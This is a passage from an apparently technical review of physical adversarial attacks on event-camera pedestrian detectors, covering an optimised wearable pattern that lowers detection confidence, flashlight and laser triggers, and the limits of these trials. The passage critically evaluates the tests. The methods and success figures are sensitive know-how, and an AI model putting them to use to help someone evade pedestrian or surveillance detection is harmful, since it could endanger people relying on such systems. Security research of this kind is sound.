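4. The detector processes the events, and backpropagation adjusts the pattern to lower the detector's confidence that it has found a pedestrian.

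The search is limited to events that moving clothes could produce, as far as the simulator is accurate, which avoids the main problem with attacks on stored recordings. During training, the researchers also varied the viewing angle and the person's size.

Lin and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the detector failed to find the person in a short sequence of event data. In simulation, with a confidence threshold of 0.25, the best pattern succeeded on 63.1% of the sequences. White clothes succeeded on 1.2%, black ones on 3.7% and a random pattern on 4.7%, so high contrast alone does not explain the effect. Covering only the legs succeeded on 21.9%, compared with 4.7% for the upper body and 1.2% for the arms. A pattern on the legs may influence the events more because legs move a lot when a person walks.

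For the physical test, the researchers printed the pattern on paper and made it into wearable clothes. They used a fixed DAVIS346 camera, which records greyscale images as well as events, to film people performing the same actions in different clothes. A conventional detector located the people in the greyscale images to provide the correct answers. The table shows how often the event-based detector missed the person.

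| Confidence threshold | Ordinary clothes, indoors | Printed pattern, indoors | Printed pattern, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.3% and 0% | 74.3% | 46.0% |
| 0.1 | 0% and 0% | 37.9% | 21.6% |
| 0.01 | 0% and 0% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| 0.001 | 0% and 0% | 0% | 0% |

The difference between the printed pattern and ordinary clothes is large at the two higher thresholds. A defender could lower the threshold to find the person again, but would probably get more false alarms.

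The test was small, with only 1,400 consecutive images per outfit, or 56 seconds at the camera's 25 images per second. The percentages are consistent with about 140 sequences of ten images, so one successful attack may mean that the detector missed the person for only 0.4 seconds. The test also didn't include ordinary clothes outdoors, so the pattern may not have caused all the failures there.

The detector performed poorly even without an attack. For people in ordinary clothes indoors, its average precision, a score lowered by missed people, false alarms and badly placed boxes, was between 9.1% and 19.2%. For white clothes in simulation, it was between 46.8% and 50.6%. The attack would be more convincing against a detector that worked well in the test environment.

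### Distance, angle, lighting and motion

Neither physical trial measured success at a range of distances or angles. Riaño and colleagues held their 75–110 lumen flashlight 20 cm from the sensor, at 45° to the centre of the lens. At greater distances, the beam spread out too much to reproduce the trigger properly. If the beam spreads like light from a point, moving the flashlight to 2 m would reduce the light at the lens to a hundredth. The laser pointer worked from several positions and distances, but the researchers do not give the distances or separate success rates.

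The physical clothing test has no breakdown by distance or angle either. The pattern worked in simulation on people at three sizes, which gives some reason to expect it to work at more than one distance. The simulations don't show at what distance the sensor could no longer distinguish the black and white squares.

Lighting probably affects lamps and clothes differently. A lamp stands out less in a brighter scene, while a printed pattern reflects a fixed share of the light that falls on it. If white paper reflects 80% of the light and black ink 5%, the paper is 16 times as bright as the ink in any room. The pattern's lower success rate outdoors may therefore be due more to the background than to the brightness. Lin and colleagues attribute it to complex, moving backgrounds and changing light, but their test doesn't separate these causes.

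Both trials filmed moving people with a stationary camera. A person standing still would produce few events for a detector to use, whatever they wore. If the camera were on a moving car or drone, stationary objects would also produce events. Neither trial tested this setup, in which a printed poster might work as an attack, but its events would have to stand out among those from every other edge in the scene.

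No documented trial combined a live scene, an event sensor and a neuromorphic chip. Riaño and colleagues used a real sensor and a spiking network but classified stored recordings, and they report no test on a chip. Lin and colleagues also analysed recordings, using a non-spiking network. The Speck2b experiments ran on a real chip but used stored gestures as input.
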